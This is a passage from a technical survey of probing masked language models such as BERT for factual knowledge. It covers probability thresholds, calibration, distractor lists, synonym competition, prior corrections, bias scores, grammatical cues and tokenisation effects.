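| ROLE-88 | BERT-large | 37.5 | 86.4 | 43.2 |

On CPRAG-34, BERT-large preferred the expected word in 27 of the 34 items, but in seven of those the gap in probability was .01 or less. On ROLE-88, half of its correct preferences had gaps that small. A tester could therefore use the same ROLE-88 predictions to report that BERT-large is sensitive to who did what in 86% of cases, or in 43% if such small gaps are excluded.

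A word can keep the same rank while its probability changes a lot. BERT-large ranked "served" first both after "which customer the waitress had", where it fits, and after "which waitress the customer had", where it doesn't. But the probability of "served" was .6 higher in the sentence where it fits, which makes it at least two and a half times as probable there. For BERT-base the difference was .37. BERT-large's predictions were clearly sensitive to the change of roles, but no other word became more probable than "served". In other pairs, swapping the nouns did change the top-ranked words. After "which girl the bear had", BERT-large's top three were "attacked", "killed" and "eaten", and none of these was in its top five when the girl and the bear swapped places.

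Changing the temperature could not alter the 79.4% preference figure for CPRAG-34, because that test compares words in the same blank. It could alter the 86.4% preference figure for ROLE-88, which compares one word across two sentences, and both of the figures that use the .01 threshold.

### Is a fixed gap fair?

Ettinger calls the .01 threshold very generous, because the corresponding gap between people's answers averages about .74 on CPRAG-34 and .23 on ROLE-88. By that standard, a model whose probabilities for "lipstick" and "mascara" differ by less than .01 seems to barely distinguish the two words.

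A fixed gap in probability is harder to reach when many words could fill the blank. In the Hamburg Airport question, the probabilities of the words that LAMA ranks differ by at most .0009, so BERT-large couldn't pass the threshold whichever word it ranked first. "Hess" fails despite being 1.65 times as probable as "Ludwig", whereas "English" is only 1.35 times as probable as "French" and passes easily, with a gap of .14.

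This probably affects ROLE-88 more, because its sentences can be completed in more ways. Ettinger grouped them by the share of people who gave the most popular answer. BERT-large's top five predictions included an expected word for 28% of the sentences where that share was at most 17%, and for 53% of those where it was more than a third. So the steeper fall on ROLE-88, from 86.4% to 43.2%, may partly reflect how many verbs fit rather than a weaker grasp of who did what. A threshold with the same ratio to the human gap as on CPRAG-34 would be about .003. Splitting the threshold results by how much people agreed would be a better check.

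The human figures are only a rough guide. Jacobs and colleagues found that models ranked people's rare answers too high and their most common answers too low, so models differ from people in the order of the answers as well as in their probabilities.

Another option is to measure the gap in log-probabilities, which amounts to using the ratio of the two words' probabilities. The gap between the top two words is then 0.3 for Mauritius, 0.1 for Hamburg Airport and 3.0 for the place where Adolphe Adam died. This seems a fairer measure of preference, because it doesn't automatically shrink when many words fit the sentence, and it stays the same when the candidates are restricted. However, it doesn't show whether either word is likely. The gap between one in a million and one in ten million is the same as the gap between 50% and 5%. Reporting the ratio together with the probability of the more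 likely word would address both problems.

### Does a high probability mean a right answer?

A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, but Petroni and colleagues found that the log-probability of BERT-large's first answer correlated strongly with whether that answer was correct.

Yoshikawa and Okazaki measured how well this filters out errors. They tracked the share of errors as they accepted more of a model's answers, starting with the most confident, and took the area under that curve, so lower is better. BERT-base scored 0.121 for capitals and 0.278 for languages, so its confidence worked better for capitals.

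They also compared several confidence measures. Lower scores are better. For BERT-base on T-REx, the probability of the top word scored 0.478 and the log-probability gap between the top two words scored 0.470. A perfect ordering, with every right answer above every wrong one, would have scored 0.344. Across all of LAMA's sources combined, the top word's probability did slightly better than the gap (0.545 against 0.548). These differences are small, but the gap has a practical advantage because changing the temperature multiplies every gap by the same factor and so can't reorder the answers.

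Filtering needs only an order, with the right answers above the wrong ones. *Calibration* is a stricter requirement, that the probabilities match how often the model is right. In the standard definition, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out, 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. To measure this, testers sort predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

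$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

B_m is one bin, |B_m| is the number of predictions in it, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with confidence of about 0.9 and gets 45 right, and makes 40 with confidence of about 0.3 and gets 12 right. Its accuracy is 0.75 in the upper bin, which is 0.15 below its confidence, and 0.3 in the lower bin, which matches its confidence. Its calibration error is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

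Guo and colleagues found that the deep image classifiers of the time were much more confident than accurate. To correct this, they chose the single temperature that gave the best probabilities on a set of labelled examples. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the predictions, so it can improve calibration without reducing accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that this is the only linear rescaling of the scores guaranteed to keep every top prediction.

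Masked models seem to be fairly well calibrated at the task they were trained for. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, masked 15% of the tokens in seven collections of text and compared RoBERTa-base's confidence with its accuracy. The calibration error was between 2.7 and 7.5 percentage points, and between 4.3 and 10.1 points when they masked half the tokens. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the word the writer used, and many of the masked words must have been easy ones such as "the", so the result doesn't show that RoBERTa's probabilities are reliable for facts.

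A few of Yoshikawa and Okazaki's examples do involve facts. BERT-base's ten most confident answers about languages had probabilities between 47% and 61%, and six of the ten were right. Ten answers are far too few to measure calibration, but these don't suggest overconfidence, since some errors are expected when even the highest probability is only 61%.

### Masked models are overconfident on BEAR

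The largest comparison so far, *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, suggests the opposite. It measures the calibration of 21 causal and 8 masked models on BEAR, using each candidate's share of the total probability assigned to the candidates. ChatGPT wrote the two extra templates for each relation.

BEAR's question about the capital of Uganda, where Kampala had a share of 65% and the runner-up 26%, illustrates the main confidence measures. The simplest is the top share, 0.65. The margin is the top share minus the next one, 0.65 − 0.26 = 0.39. The other measures use all five wordings of the question. If two more wordings yield Kampala, with shares of 80% and 70%, and the last two yield Thimphu at 90%, the average share for Kampala is (0.65 + 0.80 + 0.70) / 5 = 0.43, because the last two count as zero. Agreement ignores the shares and counts the wordings that yield Kampala, which gives three out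 of five, or 0.6. A fifth measure uses the entropy of the different answers.

The next table shows the calibration error for some of the models, using 20 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Top share | Margin | Average over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | masked | 18.1 | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.218 |
| BERT-large | masked | 19.3 | 0.452 | 0.302 | 0.198 |
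| RoBERTa-large | masked | 21.1 | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.144 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | masked | 13.5 | 0.559 | 0.412 | 0.249 |
| ModernBERT-large | masked | 22.0 | 0.400 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | causal | 21.6 | 0.247 | 0.118 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | causal | 62.2 | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |

BERT-base's calibration error of 0.454 is what a model would get if it were about 64% confident on average and right 18% of the time. Every masked model has an error of at least 0.4. Larger causal models have much lower errors, but accuracy and calibration improve together across the models, so part of their advantage may be that they are right more often.

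To separate the two, the researchers paired causal and masked models with similar accuracy and compared their *Brier scores*. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and constant 50% confidence would score 0.25. Each cell gives the causal model first.

| Causal / masked | Accuracy | Brier, margin | Brier, average over wordings |
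|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M / RoBERTa-base | 15.6 / 16.0 | 0.186 / 0.291 | 0.130 / 0.162 |
| GPT-2 medium / BERT-base | 18.4 / 18.1 | 0.179 / 0.276 | 0.110 / 0.205 |
| GPT-2 large / RoBERTa-large | 21.5 / 21.1 | 0.163 / 0.278 | 0.116 / 0.158 |
| OPT-350M / BERT-large | 19.0 / 19.3 | 0.177 / 0.285 | 0.127 / 0.196 |
| Gemma 3 270M / ModernBERT-base | 15.5 / 16.8 | 0.224 / 0.289 | 0.116 / 0.152 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B / ModernBERT-large | 21.6 / 22.0 | 0.182 / 0.262 | 0.115 / 0.148 |

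The causal model does better in every comparison. When the margin is used as the measure of confidence, all six masked models do worse than a model that always assigns 50% confidence. The causal models' margins aren't impressive either. A model that always assigned 22% confidence and was right 22% of the time would have a Brier score of about 0.17, slightly better than Qwen3.5 0.8B's 0.182.

Averaging over the wordings helps every model in the table, and it shrinks the difference between ModernBERT-large and Qwen3.5 0.8B from 0.080 to 0.033. The difference between BERT-base and GPT-2 medium hardly changes. The benefit makes sense because a model that changes its answer when the question is reworded shouldn't be 90% sure of either answer. But agreement alone is a poor measure, so the shares still matter.

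When the wordings produce different answers, the researchers take the answer that the model gave with the lowest confidence. The average and the margin are therefore applied to partly different sets of answers, and some of the average's lead may come from that choice.

Why are the masked models so overconfident here? The researchers blame the sentence score. A masked model's pseudo-log-likelihood isn't a true sentence probability, because the model makes each prediction with the rest of the sentence in view. For a text of just two words, x and y, the sum works out as

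$$\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y \mid x) = \log p(x,y) + \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

if the predictions are consistent with each other. The last term measures how strongly the two words go together, and the true log-probability on its left already includes that association. So the sum counts it twice. If "Kampala" suits "Uganda" better than "Thimphu" does, the sentence with Kampala gains once when the program masks "Kampala" and again when it masks "Uganda". The shares then look more decisive than they should.

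That account fits the good calibration He and colleagues found for single blanks, and it seems more likely than a general flaw in masked training. But the two studies also use different texts, and only one has the model choose from its whole vocabulary. Measuring single-blank calibration on BEAR's facts would help settle the question. Until then, the evidence of overconfidence applies to sentence scores over a list and isn't a reason to discount BERT-large's 55% for "English".

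Dividing each sentence's score by its number of tokens makes the confidences less extreme. Because the candidate sentences differ in length, it also reorders some of them, and the researchers found that accuracy dropped. With equal lengths, the division would only change the temperature, which preserves the order. The division also softened the predictions of one causal model, OPT-1.3B, too much, so that its confidence never exceeded 0.5.

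They also tried putting the doubt into the sentence itself, as in "Balach Marri possibly died in Afghanistan". Adding "possibly" improved calibration more consistently than adding "I'm 0% confident that", but it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average.

### More options, different calibration

A model's calibration also depends on how many answers the tester lists. The researchers took the 14 BEAR relations with 60 options and repeated the test with smaller random subsets of those options. As the list grew, both confidence and accuracy fell. In causal models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster, so the calibration error shrank considerably.

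Masked models benefited less from longer lists of options. Adding options at first lowered BERT-base's accuracy faster than its confidence, so its calibration error grew before levelling off. Beyond 15 to 20 options, longer lists did not further improve calibration for masked models or the larger causal models. The paper's general finding that more options improve calibration therefore applies mainly to small causal models.

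The number of answer options affects calibration error enough to make comparisons between tests misleading unless they account for it. Causal models had an average calibration error of 0.475 on Wiki-FACTOR, in which a model picks the true continuation of a passage from four options, and 0.213 on BEAR. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers cut BEAR to five options. GPT-2 large then got 49% of BEAR right with an error of 0.33, and OPT-6.7B got 49% of Wiki-FACTOR right with an error of 0.323.

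### Which measure for which question?

Ranks are enough to show which word a model prefers in a given sentence, and changing the temperature does not affect them. The log-probability gap is a better measure of how strong that preference is, as long as the tester also reports how probable the words are. Comparing one word across two sentences, as in ROLE-88, requires the word's probability in each.

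A tester can't tell from one answer whether BERT-large's 55% for "English" is too high or too low. They would have to collect many answers that the model gave with about 55% confidence, under the same scoring method and with the same number of options, and check whether about 55% of them were right.

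## How the list of candidate words changes the result

Adding or removing candidates at a single blank never changes the order of the others, because the tester applies the list only after the model has given every token a probability. But the list determines which words the right answer is compared with, so it affects which word ranks highest, how often a random guess would be correct, and how large a share of the probability the top word appears to have.

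One LAMA question is who owns Border TV, a British regional television company, and the expected answer is "ITV". Petroni and colleagues report BERT-large's top five answers as "Sky" (4.5%), "ITV" (3.7%), "Global" (3.3%), "Frontier" (1.7%) and "Disney" (1.4%). The table applies four different lists of candidate words to these predictions.

| Candidates | Winner | Winner's share | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
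| ITV, Disney | ITV | 73% | 50% |
| ITV, Global | ITV | 52% | 50% |
| ITV, Sky | Sky | 55% | 50% |
| ITV, Disney, Global, Sky | Sky | 35% | 25% |

BERT-large always ranks "ITV" above "Disney" and "Global" and below "Sky", yet it gets the item right with two of the lists and wrong with the other two. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the tester applies the list after the model has made its predictions. If the prompt names the options, they become part of the context and can change the probabilities.

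Distractors also have to be false. For "Sodium sulfide consists of [MASK]", LAMA expects "sodium", but BERT-large ranked "sulfur" higher, and sodium sulfide contains both. Using "sulfur" as a distractor would penalise a true answer. Words with several meanings cause similar trouble. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) discusses "orange", which is both a colour and a fruit. If a test has one item for each answer and counts only the top prediction, a model can get at most one of the two right. Their evaluation instead accepts any word from a set of right answers, most of which come from the dictionary database WordNet.

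### Easy and hard distractors

Suppose a relation has 25 possible answers and a model ranks the right one fourth. If the list includes all 25, the model gets the item wrong. If the list includes the right answer and only four of the 24 wrong ones, drawn at random, there is a 56% chance that it leaves out all three higher-ranked answers and the model gets the item right. A right answer ranked seventh out of 25 would still come first in 29% of such lists. A short random list therefore counts some near misses as correct, much as a larger k does in an open query.

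Researchers can measure this effect with SIFT, a set of 500 facts assembled in 2026. It comes from *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, which studies whether a model can use facts learned from English text when tested in Persian. Each fact has one right answer and two alternative sets of four distractors, so chance accuracy is 20% with either set. The researchers drew the random set from other answers to the same relation. For the hard set, they had Claude Opus 4.6 suggest plausible alternatives and then checked that each one was false. The hard distractors for a capital include the country's largest other city, neighbouring capitals and cities with similar names. For a birthplace, they come from the region that the person's name suggests, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian.

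The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training text | Language of the test | Hard distractors | Random distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 55.2 | 68.8 |
| English, then Persian | English | 52.6 | 66.8 |
| English, then Persian | Persian | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| English, then Persian without any sentence naming the subjects | Persian | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| English | Persian | 26.0 | 31.4 |

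The English model scored 13.6 points higher with random distractors, although the facts, templates and chance level were the same. The researchers attribute such gaps to shallow cues, such as connecting a Persian name with Iranian cities. These cues probably explain a large part of the gap, but real partial knowledge also helps a model rule out random distractors, for example when it has learned which country a scientist worked in but not which city.

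The model in the last row had no training on Persian text, yet it scored 31.4% in Persian with random distractors. The researchers use this model's scores, rather than the 20% expected by chance, as the floor. The model that never saw the subjects' names in Persian scored 11 points above that floor with random distractors but only about six points above it with hard ones.

Easy distractors can even reverse a conclusion. The researchers took the facts that this model got right in English and checked how many it also got right in Persian. With hard distractors, it got 41.5% right for globally famous subjects and 25.0% for Persian-related ones. With random distractors, it got 48.7% and 55.2%, so the Persian-related facts seemed to transfer better. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the 25.0% is based on only about 24 facts, the few Persian-related ones that the model got right in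 English. Easy distractors are still a plausible cause, since a random list seldom contains a second Iranian city.

These models are all causal, have 572 million parameters, and score a whole sentence for each candidate, so the results apply to masked models only by analogy. The arithmetic of near misses holds for any ranking, but the gap between easy and hard distractors could be larger or smaller for BERT.

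Distractors that seem hard to a person may not be hard for the model. In one of Ettinger's items, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow his neighbour's [MASK]. BERT-large's top five predictions were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". A careful tester might offer "saw" with other tools as distractors, but BERT-large ranked all the tools below those five words. The tester could instead take distractors from the model's top predictions, as Kassner and Schütze did when they chose misleading words. This makes the test as hard as possible for that model, but makes scores hard to compare across models. Typed querying avoids this choice by using every answer in the relation as a candidate, provided the data include the wrong answers that the model ranks highly.

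### Several spellings of one answer

In LAMA, the expected answer for the party of Gordon Scholes, an Australian politician, is "Labor". BERT-large ranked "Labour" first, with 27%, followed by "Conservative" (20%), "Green" (9%), "Liberal" (6%) and "Labor" (6%). The result of a forced choice from a list of parties therefore depends on which spelling the tester includes. "Conservative" ranks first by a wide margin if the list has "Labor" but not "Labour", while BERT-large gives the right party if the list has "Labour" instead.

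Capitalization can matter as much. For the position that Pope Clement VII held, BERT-large gave "cardinal" a probability of 9%, "Pope" 8% and the expected answer, "pope", 7%. The two forms of the right answer total about 16%, well ahead of "cardinal", but each ranks below it separately.

Adding up the probabilities of a word's variants doesn't always help the right answer, because wrong answers have variants too. For the footballer Patrick Oboya's position, "midfielder" and "midfield" together get 16%, but the wrong answers "centre" and "center" get 25%. A tester who accepts several forms of the right answer should therefore also group the forms of each wrong answer, so that the comparison doesn't favor the right one.

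Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Their main example is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list, but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed. Another option, "puddle", may rank first because it has fewer synonyms. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" first when the other option was "U.S. of A."

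Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, to test whether competition between different wordings lowers scores. In one question, the options are that a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher probability. They then reversed the question and compared how probable "the bar closed" was after each cause. This scored the same words for both options, so probability was no longer split between different wordings of a cause, and 3 AM got the higher score. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original question, but left it at about −12 in the reversed one.

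They conclude that surface form competition is the main reason ordinary scoring does worse than their corrected method. The individual example is convincing, but the overall results are less so. If competition lowered the scores by many points, ordinary scoring should improve when the questions are reversed. Among the four sizes of GPT-3, the score stayed the same for one, rose by one point for another, and fell for the other two, from 79.2% to 79.0% and from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed questions are less natural, which may have hidden some improvement.

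Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when synonyms can't have changed the winner. Let c₁ and c₂ be the two most probable candidates on the list C. Competition from unlisted synonyms can't matter if

$$1 - \sum_{c \in C} p(c) \;<\; p(c_1) - p(c_2)$$

The left side is all the probability outside the list. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the other 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would raise "puddle" only to 0.45, which is still below 0.55.

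The same check works for a single blank in a masked model. For the official language of Mauritius, BERT-large gave "English" 55% and "French" 41%. All other words share about 4%, which is less than the 14-point gap, so no set of synonyms could reverse the order. For Gordon Scholes, a choice between "Conservative" and "Labor" leaves 74% outside the list, which is more than the 15-point gap, so the check fails. Competition does change the winner here, because "Labour" accounts for 27 of those 74 points.

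Failing the condition doesn't prove that anything went wrong. The four candidates for Border TV's owner together have only 13% of the probability, so the condition fails by a wide margin, but the remaining 87% may not be on other names for ITV. Many blanks are this open, and for those the check will rarely show whether anything went wrong.

A higher total probability on the listed answers doesn't always mean better accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues raised the total by adding worked examples and by naming the options in the prompt, which mostly taught the models which strings to produce. For two of the six models they tested, OPT 30B and a smaller version of GPT-3, accuracy was highest when the total was lowest. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, including the question in the prompt raised the total by only about three points on average but accuracy by about 12.

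Neither paper tested masked models. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are causal models, as are five of the six models Wiegreffe and colleagues used. The sixth, FLAN-T5, has a separate encoder that reads the question, but it also writes its answer from left to right. The inequality is arithmetic and applies to any model, but the evidence about how often competition lowers scores applies less directly to masked models.

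### Correcting for words that are likely anyway

A common word may win because it is probable in almost any sentence of that kind. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each candidate's probability by its probability after a short, uninformative prompt. They call the result *domain-conditional pointwise mutual information*:

$$\text{PMI}_{DC}(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

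Here y is a candidate, x is the full question and x_domain is the uninformative prompt. For the question about the bar, x is "The bar closed because" and x_domain is "because". A score above zero means the question made the candidate more probable than the uninformative prompt did. The score uses an uninformative prompt instead of no prompt because GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave very erratic probabilities to answers without context.

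The correction was best or tied for best among the methods they compared on 62% to 87% of the tests, depending on model size. The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest GPT-3 on six of these tests. The "prior alone" column shows accuracy when the model picks the most probable option after the uninformative prompt, without the question.

| Test | Chance | Prior alone | Ordinary probability | Corrected |
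|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge | about 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy | about 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 53.5 |

On OpenbookQA, choosing by the prior alone gives the right answer far less often than chance, so the wrong options must tend to be more common phrases. Dividing by the prior removes that disadvantage, and accuracy rises by 25 points. On ARC Easy and HellaSwag, the prior does better than chance, so dividing by it removes useful information. Holtzman and colleagues give a similar explanation for ARC Easy, where many right answers are stock phrases. COPA's prior is also slightly helpful, but the correction still improves the score. The pattern suggests that the gains depend heavily on how test writers wrote the wrong options,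 not only on synonyms.

Correcting for the candidate words' prior probabilities can reverse a model's choice. In an invented example, a model fills the blank in "The native language of Owen Hughes is [MASK]", and the tester allows only "English" and "Welsh". The tester gets the priors by hiding the name.

| Word | Name hidden | Name shown | Ratio | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
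| Welsh | 0.002 | 0.06 | 30 | 3.40 |

Ordinary scoring picks "English" because it is five times as probable as "Welsh". The corrected score picks "Welsh" because the name made "Welsh" 30 times as probable and "English" slightly less probable.

The better choice depends on the test. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) × p(y), so dividing by the prior p(y) leaves a score proportional to p(x | y), the probability of the question given the answer. This is the right score if both languages are equally common among the test's answers. "Welsh" is then 40 times as likely as "English", provided the model's probabilities are accurate. BEAR is balanced in this way, so the correction suits it in principle.

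If the test instead includes people in the proportions found in the world, the prior is evidence about the right answer. Most people with Welsh names grew up speaking English. In the example, "English" would be right for five in six of the people who speak one of these two languages, and the corrected score would be wrong about all five. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly note that the correction penalises any answer that is right for many questions.

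The correction is also sensitive to small errors in the prior of a rare word. If the true prior for "Welsh" were 0.001 instead of 0.002, its ratio would double. The correction may do little for newer models. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it always helped when the prompt didn't list the options, but usually lowered accuracy for the strongest models they tested, which do best when the options are listed.

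### Pronouns and bias tests

A forced choice can also measure a preference when there is no right answer, as in bias tests. To test whether BERT associates programming with men, a researcher can compare "he" and "she" in "[MASK] is a programmer". But "he" may be more probable for almost any job, so a preference for "he" in this one sentence is weak evidence of a specific association with programming.

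Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, therefore divide by a prior, two years before Holtzman and colleagues proposed their version for GPT models. They mask the job as well, which gives "[MASK] is a [MASK]", and read the probabilities of "he" and "she" at the first blank. The bias score is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{he} \mid S)}{p(\text{he} \mid S_0)} - \log\frac{p(\text{she} \mid S)}{p(\text{she} \mid S_0)}$$

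where S is the sentence with the job and S₀ is the one without it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that "he" falls from 0.50 to 0.40 when the job appears, and "she" rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The score is −0.22 − 0.69 = −0.92, so the job is associated with women, although the model would still fill the blank with "he" twice as often. Here the correction is clearly useful, because the question is what the job changes. Someone who wants to know which pronoun a program built on BERT will produce should look at the uncorrected probabilities.

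Kurita and colleagues applied the score to job titles, skills and adjectives. BERT associated 88.5% of the titles of well-paid jobs more strongly with "he" than with "she", along with 84.0% of the skills, 80.0% of the positive traits and 78.9% of the negative ones. Oddly, the shares for positive and negative traits are almost equal. The prior may be the reason. If BERT happens to favour "she" more in the sentence with two blanks than in ordinary sentences with an adjective, nearly every adjective will seem to be associated with "he". Averaging the prior over many adjectives could test this.

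Kurita and colleagues also compared their score with WEAT, an older test that measures how close words' vectors are to one another. On BERT, WEAT showed no statistically significant bias in any of five categories, such as men with careers and women with family, while the new score showed it in all five. But the two tests didn't use the same words. Many of WEAT's words made the template sentences ungrammatical, so for their own score they replaced them with simpler ones such as "he", "she" and "flower". Some of the difference in results may come from the choice of words.

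A small classifier was trained on BERT's vectors to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, as a test of whether the bias affects a practical task. It chose neither person more often when the pronoun was female, especially when the topic had a high male bias score. The correlation was 0.21, statistically significant but weak.

Later researchers have kept using the method. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) applies it to sentences such as "He is a kindergarten teacher", and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) includes it among its tests for European languages. *The SAME score* (2022) argues that the method measures bias in one model's word predictions and may be unreliable for comparing models. This objection seems fair, since two models can differ in their priors as well as in their associations, but it matters less when the goal is only to learn how one masked model fills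 blanks.

### Grammar that gives the answer away

The words around a blank can determine which candidate a model chooses, regardless of what it knows about the subject. In English, for example, "a" comes before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. Ettinger found that BERT-large follows this rule closely. For "A hammer is a [MASK]", its top five predictions were "hammer", "tool", "weapon", "nail" and "device". For "A hammer is an [MASK]", they were "object", "instrument", "axe", "implement" and "explosive".

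Suppose a tester asks BERT to complete "A moth is an [MASK]" with "insect", "bird" or "tool". Only "insect" fits the article, so a model could pass without having learned anything about moths. Cao, Yamada and colleagues criticise an earlier study for always matching the article to the right answer, because the score then reflects this hint as well as the model's knowledge. They run every sentence with both "a" and "an" and combine the results, since an article chosen at random would still favour some words. In a forced choice, the tester could also pick candidates that all take the same article.

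A fixed template can also make the right answer less likely. LAMA asks about occupations with "[X] is a [MASK] by profession". For the politician Paul Toungui, BERT-large's top five predictions were "lawyer", "journalist", "teacher", "doctor" and "physician", all of which fit "a". The article does no harm here because "politician" fits it too, but it would make "actor" or "engineer" less likely for someone else. For "English bulldog is a subclass of [MASK]", BERT-large gave "dogs" 74% and the expected "dog" only 9%, because the plural sounds more natural.

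French prepositions also limit which countries fit the blank, so a choice between India ("en Inde") and Mexico ("au Mexique") is partly a grammar test. Giving each country its own preposition creates two different sentences. If fewer countries can follow "au" than "en", each country that follows "au" tends to get a larger share of the probability, which favors "Mexique" for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested. Limiting the list to countries that take the same preposition is safer, though it leaves fewer candidates.

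Kassner and colleagues found that bad grammar had almost no effect on mBERT's overall score with typed querying. Across 14 languages, mBERT scored 24% with their machine-translated templates and 23% with another team's manual translations, which accounted for grammatical gender and inflection.

*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* found a much larger effect in Llama 2, a causal model that had to rank the right answer above 50 others of the same type. The researchers used Google Translate on each complete sentence instead of inserting names into a translated template. Accuracy rose from 58% to 67% in Czech, from 51% to 59% in Russian and from 55% to 79% in Indonesian, but didn't change in Spanish. Better grammar doesn't explain all of the gains, because Google Translate also sometimes added helpful details, such as the fact that a title belongs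 to a film, and corrected some badly translated templates.

One of those templates shows that a model choosing from a list of candidates may need little of the question. The original Czech template translated "capital" as *kapitál*, which means capital in the financial sense. Correcting the word raised Llama 2's accuracy from 52% to 89% when it had to name a country's capital, but only from 79% to 83% when it had to name the country from the capital. In the second task, the city's name was nearly enough to identify the country, whatever the rest of the sentence said.

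Word endings can also affect the result in languages like Czech and Russian, where a city's name changes form after "in". In the four Slavic languages tested, Llama 2 ranked the correctly inflected form of the right answer about six to nine places higher, on average, than the dictionary form. Inflecting the right answer but leaving the distractors in their dictionary forms would therefore favor the right answer. Using the dictionary form for every candidate is fairer, but names that don't change form after "in" would still have an advantage.

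## How tokenisation changes the result

BERT's output layer scores each vocabulary entry separately, so a masked position can return only one token. If the tokenizer splits a name into two or more tokens, the name has no score of its own. The tester has to drop the name or combine the scores of its pieces, and the method of combining them can change which answer ranks first.

### How a tokenizer splits words

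BERT's tokenizer uses a method called *WordPiece*, while GPT-2 and RoBERTa use *byte-pair encoding*. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) describe both in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*. Each method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins two neighbouring pieces into a new entry, until the vocabulary reaches a size that the designers chose. Byte-pair encoding joins the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. WordPiece joins the pair with the highest value of

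$$\frac{\#(ab)}{\#(a)\,\#(b)}$$

where #(ab) is how often piece a comes directly before piece b, and #(a) and #(b) are how often each piece occurs at all. To invent some numbers, suppose one pair occurs 100 times, and its pieces occur 1,000 and 500 times. Another pair occurs 60 times, and its pieces occur 80 and 100 times. Byte-pair encoding joins the first pair, because 100 is more than 60. WordPiece joins the second, because 60 / (80 × 100) is 0.0075 and 100 / (1,000 × 500) is only 0.0002.

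To split a new word, byte-pair encoding applies the merges it learned, in the order it learned them. WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then does the same with what is left. With either method, common words usually stay whole and rarer ones are split into pieces.

### Names that one mask can't return

BERT comes in a cased version, which keeps capital letters, and an uncased version, which first converts everything to lower case. Wiland and colleagues point out that uncased BERT has "togo" as a single token, while cased BERT splits "Togo" into "To" and "##go". (WordPiece puts ## before a piece that continues a word.) Only uncased BERT can therefore complete "Lomé is the capital of [MASK]" correctly, regardless of what either model has learned about Togo. Similarly, multilingual BERT's tokenizer keeps "Hamburg" whole but splits the French "Hambourg"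 into "Ham" and "##bourg", so the closest the model can get to the French name with a single mask is "Ham".

Wiland and colleagues counted how many of 194 country names a test would exclude if it accepted only single tokens. It would exclude 27% for uncased BERT, 32% for cased BERT and 88% for RoBERTa. Some of these exclusions are unavoidable, because multi-word names such as Sri Lanka are never single tokens in these vocabularies. But RoBERTa's figure looks strangely high, given that its vocabulary is larger than BERT's.

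### The space before a word

The likely explanation is how RoBERTa's tokenizer handles spaces. It attaches the space before a word to the word itself, so "France" in the middle of a sentence and "France" at the start of a text are different vocabulary entries with different scores. A word can also be a single token with its space but several tokens without it.

Wiland and colleagues don't specify which form they counted, but another of their figures suggests that they left the space out. By their count, RoBERTa-base would lose all of LAMA's facts about musical instruments, compared with 59% for XLM-RoBERTa-base. Yet RoBERTa's vocabulary contains "piano" and "guitar" as single tokens when the space is included. If they left it out, the 88% applies to country names at the start of a text, and the loss at a blank later in a sentence should be much smaller. The same doubt applies to their estimate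 that RoBERTa-base would lose 63% of LAMA's facts.

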